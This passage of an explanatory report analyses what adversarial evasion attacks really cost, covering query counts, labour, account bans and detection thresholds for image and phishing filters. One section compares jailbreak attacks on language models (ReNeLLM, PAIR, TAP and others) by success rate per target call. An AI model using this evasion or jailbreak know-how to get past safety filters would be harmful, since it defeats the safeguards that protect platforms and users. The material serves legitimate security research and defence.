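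Suya and colleagues found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that assume less knowledge. For example, ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models, had been compared by its developers with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could and called the result Hybrid-Square. It first prepares an adversarial example on the surrogates and sends it to the target. If that example fails, it runs the ordinary Square Attack.

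| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Hybrid-Square's average of 117 queries doesn't show how widely the number varied between pictures. If the pictures that needed a search took as many queries as Square Attack's average, which was over 2,000, they made up only about 5% of the total, and the attack succeeded on the other 95% with one query.

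The survey also found little research on some common situations. Just one of the 164 attacks was designed specifically for services that return scores for only a few top labels. Few attacks use a large dataset that only partly resembles the target's, although attackers can easily collect such data from the internet. Estimates of an attack's cost are therefore least certain in some of the settings where real attackers are most likely to work.

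### What changes when time replaces iterations

Because transfer attacks need so few queries, researchers often compare them after the same number of iterations, or rounds of improvement on the surrogate. The usual number is ten for untargeted attacks, and Suya and colleagues took 40 as the standard for targeted ones. They argue that an attacker has no reason to stop at either number and cares about how long an attack takes.

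One benchmark ran 11 transfer attacks for 30 minutes per batch of pictures. At equal numbers of iterations, MIDI-FGSM looked slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But it was nearly twice as fast, so it could complete more iterations in the same time and then did better. With enough iterations, its success rate in a targeted test rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than a third attack, Admix-FGSM, needed for 40 iterations.

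Zheng and colleagues found that most untargeted transfer attacks stopped improving after about 50 iterations, while several that use momentum performed best after ten and then got worse. Running every attack for the same number of iterations therefore puts some at a disadvantage.

An attacker may also not know when to stop refining an adversarial example on the surrogates. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but their success against the target kept increasing long afterwards. Against one robustly trained target, success peaked after about ten iterations, even though the attack's own measure of progress on the surrogate kept improving. Testing intermediate examples on the target would help the attacker decide when to stop, but each test uses a query.

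Running time can also change how query-based attacks compare, so Suya and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the number of queries. They also recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, smaller perturbations and robustly trained targets. When every attack succeeds on nearly every picture, the test reveals little about which would do better against a difficult target. Against a robustly trained target, the success rates of the best and worst transfer attacks differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

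### Language-model attacks under a shared budget

The same problem affects research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) retested 11 jailbreak attacks, allowing each the same maximum number of target calls. A target call is one answer generated by the model under attack, even if that answer is a refusal, is blocked, or was requested together with others.

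The main test allowed 100 target calls per harmful request. It used 200 requests from the HarmBench collection and 100 from JailbreakBench. The five targets were GPT-4o, two open-weight OpenAI models and two Llama 3.1 models. Another model judged each answer, and the attack stopped at the first one that the judge considered successful.

This table gives the average success rates of five of the attacks on JailbreakBench. The last column divides the average number of target calls by the success rate at 100 calls. He et al. count 100 calls for each failed request, so the result is the true number of target calls per success.

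| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls | Target calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 4.5 |
| BoN | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% | 59 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% | 52 |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% | 54 |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 101 |

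ReNeLLM had the highest success rate at every budget, but the order of the other attacks changed with the budget. TAP was ahead of BoN up to ten calls, equal at 30 and behind at 100. PAIR ranked last of the eight attacks compared at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Ranking the attacks by calls per success changes the order again. BoN had a higher success rate than TAP at 100 calls but needed about 8% more calls for each success.

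He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the models and found that the general shape of the results was stable. The uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped at individual budgets, so small differences in the table aren't enough to tell which attack is better.

The target model matters more than these small differences. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReNeLLM had an average success rate of 35.3% within 20 calls. Failed attempts alone would add about 37 calls per success, compared with a total of 4.5 calls in the main test. The test on these three models used a different judge, but that probably explains little of the gap, because ReNeLLM's success rates under that judge were 96% and 83% on the two OpenAI models from the main test.

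### Calls to the attacker's own model

Some of these attacks use a second language model to write prompts, and He and colleagues count calls to this model separately. On the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with a budget of one call to the target, but averaged 17.5 calls to the second model. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls to reach the same rate, but averaged only 7.1 calls to the second model. No attack that used a second model was best on both measures at every success rate.

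Even these two counts are incomplete. ReNeLLM uses a separate model to check its prompts, and He and colleagues include those checks in neither count. They also leave out judging, although a real attacker would have to read the answers or pay for a model to assess them. The choice of attacker model can also change the results considerably. With a different attacker model of about the same size, the AutoDAN attack's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%.

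One attack that made no calls to an attacker model did better than all but one of the attacks that used a second model. It used eight handwritten templates and succeeded on an average of 91.2% of the JailbreakBench requests, with at most eight target calls per request, or fewer than nine per success. But somebody had to write the templates, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't count such work. It also leaves out prices and token counts. They allowed up to 3,072 tokens for each answer from a reasoning model and 1,024 for other answers, so one target call could cost three times as much as another at the same price per token.

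### What should a paper report?

A reader could calculate the cost of an attack in most settings if papers reported:

- the success rate at several budgets, along with the cap and the stopping rule
- the average number of queries per attempt, including failures
- the number of flagged queries as well as the total
- the models, data and starting pictures that the attacker needs, and any queries used to find them or to tune the attack
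- the number of rounds that have to follow one another, and the running time on stated hardware
- the length of queries and answers, if the service charges by the token
- the permitted perturbation, and whether the test included rounding and preprocessing

Researchers could combine some of these into a single cost, but only by assuming particular prices. Some jailbreak studies add up the computation used by all the models involved. He and colleagues object that equal amounts of computation can involve very different numbers of calls to the target, and those calls expose the attacker to detection and rate limits. Providers of closed models also generally don't publish how much computation an answer takes.

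Every paper should therefore still report the plain query count. Researchers can measure it directly for any attack that queries a model, and readers can apply their own prices to it. Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack took a median of 11,550 queries, which would have cost about $28 at Clarifai's old price and would cost about $17 at Google's current price. If the paper had reported only the $28, readers would have had to find the old price to work out the current cost.

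## When does a saving in queries make an attack cheaper?

An attack that needs a tenth of the queries costs a tenth as much only if all of its costs are proportional to the number of queries. Some usually aren't, such as the time the attacker spends writing a program. The saving therefore depends on how much of the original cost came from queries.

### The share that depends on queries

Call the total cost C and the share of it that depends on queries s. The query-related part is sC and the rest is (1 − s)C. If a better attack divides the number of queries by k, the query-related part falls to sC/k and the rest stays the same. Dividing the new total by C gives

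new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − s + s/k

A tenfold reduction in queries cuts the total cost by 81% if queries account for 90% of it (1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original remains), but by only 9% if they account for 10% (1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91 remains). Amdahl's law describes the same relationship for a program's running time when only part of the program speeds up.

| Query-related share of the cost | Half the queries | A tenth | A hundredth | None |
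|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | 91% | 90.1% | 90% |

Each reduction in queries also leaves less money for the next one to save. Suppose an attack costs $100, of which $90 depends on the number of queries. A tenfold reduction in queries saves $81. Of the remaining $19, only $9 depends on queries, so a second tenfold reduction saves $8.10.

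If the better attack needs extra preparation, it is still cheaper as long as that preparation costs less than s × (1 − 1/k) of the original total. In the two examples with a tenfold reduction, the limits are 81% and 9%.

The formula assumes that all query-related costs fall by the same factor, but an attack designed to avoid flags may increase fees while using up fewer accounts. One then has to divide each cost by its own factor before adding the costs.

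### One saving in three settings

Suppose a new attack needs 1,000 queries instead of 10,000. At Google's list price for image labels, the fee falls from $15 to $1.50.

On a platform with free uploads, the attacker uses up accounts instead of money. If the filter flags half the queries and the attacker replaces an account after every seven flags, the old attack causes 5,000 flags and uses up 715 accounts, while the new one causes 500 flags and uses up 72 accounts.

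In the third setting, the attacker has one account that survives the whole attack but can make only 2,400 posts a day. The saving in queries cuts the attack from a little over four days' worth of that limit to ten hours' worth. Under X's newer limit of 50 original posts a day for free accounts, it cuts the attack from 200 days to 20.

The cost falls by about 90% in all three settings, but this figure excludes the attacker's own work. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* gives a rough idea of how much work an attack can take. In the contest it describes, participants changed phishing pages to evade machine-learning detectors, and CUJO AI's own testers needed "a few days of intense effort" to reach the maximum score.

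The next table uses an assumed labor cost of $1,200, for three eight-hour days at $50 an hour, and an assumed cost to the attacker of $100 for each day of waiting. An account costs either 8 cents, which is about the average price of a phone check for Meta's platforms, or an assumed $10, which also covers everything else the account needs.

| Setting | Query-related cost, old attack | Query-related cost, new attack | Total with labour, old attack | Total with labour, new attack | Saving |
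|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service | $15 | $1.50 | $1,215 | $1,201.50 | 1% |
| Platform, accounts at 8 cents | $57 | $6 | $1,257 | $1,206 | 4% |
| Platform, accounts at $10 | $7,150 | $720 | $8,350 | $1,920 | 77% |
| Limit of 2,400 posts a day | $417 | $42 | $1,617 | $1,242 | 23% |

The same reduction in queries thus saves from 1% to 77%. At a paid service, the attacker saves $13.50, which pays for about 16 minutes of work at the assumed wage. If the new attack takes half an hour longer to set up, the old one is cheaper for a single picture.

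Researchers rarely count this work. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature, not optimising an adversarial example.

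### Fewer queries can take more time

The phishing contest shows that the number of queries can be a poor measure of effort. Nine participants competed over six weeks in August and September 2021. They earned points for getting pages past the detectors, and the number of queries decided ties. Four reached the maximum of 70 points, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Another made 110,222 queries and scored only 3 points.

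According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the team that won with 320 queries was the last of the top four to submit, while the team that came third with 608 was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing pages and detectors. The order of submission doesn't show how many hours each team worked, since the winners may have started late. But if they spent even one extra hour on saving those 288 queries, that hour would not have been worthwhile outside the contest, because 288 queries cost 43 cents at Google's price for image labels.

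A tight query budget can also rule out a method. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's site, describes how one team in a competition considered training copies of the detectors and attacking those. The leader at the time had reached the maximum score with 343 queries, and each submission of a full set of pages used 70. The team couldn't collect enough answers to train a copy and still compete, so it relied on its knowledge of phishing and on luck.

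### When a small saving matters

In the formula, an attack's cost falls smoothly as the number of queries falls. In practice, a small reduction can save a lot if it brings the attack below a threshold, and a larger one can save nothing if it doesn't.

Google, for example, offers 1,000 free label queries a month, so an attacker would pay $13.50 for 10,000 queries and nothing for 1,000. Reducing the attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would save no money.

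Accounts also come in whole numbers. With seven flags per account, an attack that causes 14 flags needs two accounts, as does one that causes eight, but one that causes seven needs only one. The extra account hardly matters at 8 cents, but it matters a great deal to an attacker who has only one account and can't easily replace it.

The most important threshold may be the point at which a provider notices the attack. Eykholt and colleagues ran Square Attack 100 times against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Without monitoring, it always succeeded, after an average of 63 queries. With a version of the Blacklight detector that stored only the last 50 queries, the attack succeeded 24 times, after an average of 12 queries, and was detected the other 76 times, after an average of 17.

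At Google's price, 63 queries cost less than ten cents, so using fewer would save this attacker little in fees. But an attack that usually finished within ten queries would probably escape detection far more often. The attacker would succeed more often and might keep the account.

Profitability is also a threshold, since an attack must cost less than it is worth to the attacker. If getting a picture past a filter is worth $50, lowering the cost from $60 to $40 makes the attack worthwhile, but lowering it from $200 to $100 does not, even though that saves five times as much.

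### Reusing the program or the result

An attacker who runs the same program on many pictures can spread the labour cost across them. The table below uses the $1,200 labour cost and the $15 and $1.50 fees from above, without volume discounts.

| Pictures | Labour per picture | Total per picture, 10,000 queries | Total per picture, 1,000 queries | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,215 | $1,201.50 | 1% |
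| 100 | $12 | $27 | $13.50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | $1.20 | $16.20 | $2.70 | 83% |

Query efficiency therefore matters much more to someone who attacks a service routinely than to someone with a single picture. If the attack that uses fewer queries takes eight more hours to program, at a cost of $400, its savings cover that cost after 30 pictures.

Published code has a similar effect because it lowers the fixed cost for everyone. Suya and colleagues, for example, released code for testing black-box attacks. An attacker who can start from existing code and needs only half an hour spends $25 on labour instead of $1,200. Reducing the fee from $15 to $1.50 then lowers the total cost for one picture by 34%.

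A saving in queries matters less when the attacker reuses a finished adversarial example, because the cost of the search is divided among all the uses. Suppose a spammer posts the same example 1,000 times, each time from a new account that costs 8 cents. Leaving out labour, the original attack adds 1.5 cents to each post, for a total of 9.5 cents. With a tenth of the queries, the total is 8.15 cents, a saving of only 14%.

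This works only as long as the platform doesn't recognise the picture. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that a less noticeable change may let an attacker use the same attack for longer before anyone detects it. Additional queries that make the change smaller can therefore be worth their cost. If 1,000 more queries cost $1.50 and let the attacker post the picture another 100 times, each additional post costs 1.5 cents.

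### What else could the attacker do?

Attackers can choose among several methods, so lowering the cost of a query-based attack changes their behaviour only if that attack becomes better than the alternatives. Suppose changing a picture by hand takes 15 minutes at $50 an hour and works half the time. If the attacker can try another picture after a failure, each success costs $25 on average. Cutting the cost of a query-based attack from $40 to $30 per success would not change this attacker's choice, but cutting it from $30 to $20 would.

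#### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack avoids flags during preparation but succeeds less often because the attacker hasn't adapted the picture to the target, as Debenedetti and colleagues note.

The lower success rate matters more to an attacker who needs one particular picture. Suppose 20% of transferred pictures get past the filter. An attacker who can use any picture from a large collection triggers an average of four flags per success, compared with 79 for the flag-avoiding version of RayS on the commercial nudity detector. An attacker with a single picture has an 80% chance of failing, and further attempts with the same surrogate may well fail for the same reason.

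An attacker can also combine the two methods, as in Hybrid-Square, and search only if the transferred picture fails. A query-efficient search is then less valuable, because the attacker needs it for only some of the pictures.

Sometimes a transfer attack is the only option. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to get past a detector on a victim's computer. The attacker can't send test files to that detector and learn the results, so cutting a search from 39,000 queries to 39 would not help.

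A transfer attack still requires computing time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) varied the number of candidate changes its attack tried at each step. Trying more candidates generally improved the success rate only a little, and beyond a certain number the extra computation brought diminishing returns.

#### Simple changes

Attackers can often make a large, obvious change without any search. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and have to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Their viewers don't mind if the picture has an odd border or comes from a camera pointed at a television. Senders of image spam design their pictures from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

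Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system that an attacker could defeat only with an imperceptible change. Attackers would often benefit from a subtler change, but a more obvious one or a different starting picture would usually work too.

Attacks in research papers use much of their query count to make the change smaller. An attacker who doesn't need a small change can stop earlier or skip the search. Debenedetti and colleagues counted the adversarial examples that got past the commercial nudity detector as successes, even though the changes were noticeable, because they preserved what the pictures showed.

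Simple changes have a disadvantage, which follows from another of Gilmer and colleagues' arguments. If a method doesn't depend on the model, the defender can collect examples of it and train the next model on them. For instance, a filter can learn to recognise pictures with odd borders. A query-based attack searches for the current model's mistakes, so attackers can run it again after each update. As filters learn to handle simple changes, query-based attacks may become more attractive even if their cost stays the same.

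#### Another way in

The attacker may not have to fool the model at all. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is a stop sign. Researchers have shown that stickers can make a self-driving car's classifier misread the sign, but designing them takes expertise and the result may not work on a real car. Anyone can knock the sign over, and then no classifier will detect it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a realistic assessment has to compare how easy an attack is with how well it works.

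Eykholt and colleagues make a similar point about the published attack on a hospital's detector of improper access to patient records. A doctor or nurse would probably need help from the hospital's technical staff to carry it out, but anyone on that staff willing to help could bypass the detector entirely.

### What have real attackers chosen?

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse of AI systems, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They also ran the phishing study that NIST describes, which used data from a company whose detector relies on deep learning.

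The researchers' slides list about 9,000 uncertain pages in July 2022, while NIST reports 4,600. Most of these pages simply looked different from anything in the training data. According to Eykholt and colleagues, none of the attackers who deliberately disguised their pages used a published adversarial attack.

This is good evidence that simple methods can still confuse a modern detector, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use queries. An attacker might have cropped a page in several ways and tested each version on the detector, and the finished page wouldn't show the earlier attempts. The researchers also examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so their sample would leave out any attack that made the detector confident a phishing page was harmless.

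Their case study of Facebook's spam detection suggests why attackers may find it hard to make a long series of queries on a large platform. The system has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

An attacker therefore may not know whether the model rejected a post or an earlier layer stopped it for some other reason. If only one post in ten reached the model, a search that needs 1,000 of the model's answers would take 10,000 posts. Answers also take time to arrive. If each took an hour, an attacker who had to wait for every answer would need almost two weeks for RayS's 328 queries. Reducing the number of queries could save much more here than at a paid service, but the attack may still be impractical.

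Eykholt and colleagues examined four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Three came from security researchers:

- SpiderSilk found source code and passwords belonging to the face recognition company Clearview AI on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to get information about the model.
- Silent Break Security discovered that the email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in the headers of scanned emails. The researchers sent many emails, trained a surrogate on the scores and used it to design emails that got past the filter.
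- Kaspersky tested its own malware detector by training a surrogate on the detector's answers.

The fourth was a real crime in 2018, when two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to get past a face recognition system and issue fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues consider this closer to brute force than to a sophisticated attack. The system apparently allowed unlimited attempts, so a method that needed fewer queries would have saved the fraudsters little.

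In all four cases, the attacker could query the model freely or could have obtained a copy of it. Four cases are too few to show what attackers usually do, and in three of them nobody was trying to make money from the attack.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers mostly repeat the earlier finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. Outsiders generally can't query such a detector, and the paper considers the most practical attack to be simple changes made without feedback. The 2025 study of the malware detector also mentions that real attackers might try random changes instead of computing gradients.

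Researchers disagree about how well query-based attacks work on commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that they are less effective against cloud services than earlier papers claimed, and attributes the difference to several common mistakes in those papers. However, Liu and colleagues' DPAttack succeeded on most pictures at four commercial image-labelling services in 2026. This suggests that some of these attacks now work on real services for a few cents, but it doesn't refute the earlier criticism, because DPAttack is a newer attack and any change in the top label counted as a success.

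The largest alleged query campaigns of 2026, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies, aimed instead to copy a model's abilities. This makes economic sense because a company can reuse a copied ability for all its customers, while an adversarial example may get only one picture past one filter.

### Could query-based evasion become more common?

The lack of known cases may mean that these attacks have been too expensive. If so, they could become more common as they need fewer queries.

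But query fees alone probably can't explain why attackers haven't used query-based attacks more. RayS appeared in 2020, and at the prices above it costs about 50 cents per picture in fees or $2 in accounts. If these costs were the main obstacle, we would expect to see such attacks on image filters already. Labour, limited access and simpler alternatives seem more likely explanations.

Those obstacles could shrink too. A ready-made tool would save each new attacker most of the work, and a language model that can adapt published code to a particular service might do the same. Using fewer queries would then have a larger effect, because queries would make up more of the remaining cost.

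Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. If a filter accepts an adversarial example and no one reports it, nobody has a reason to record an incident. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this on their poster, writing that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". They recommend more research on how to recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

The search for an adversarial example is easier to notice than the example itself. RayS caused 172 flags before it got a typical picture past the nudity detector, and Eykholt and colleagues argue that even a few hundred rejected queries are enough to alert a defender. A platform that keeps rejected uploads could search them for long series of nearly identical pictures, including series that an attacker divided among several accounts. This would probably reveal older attacks such as RayS, but it would work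 less well for DPAttack, which may leave only a few dozen rejected pictures.
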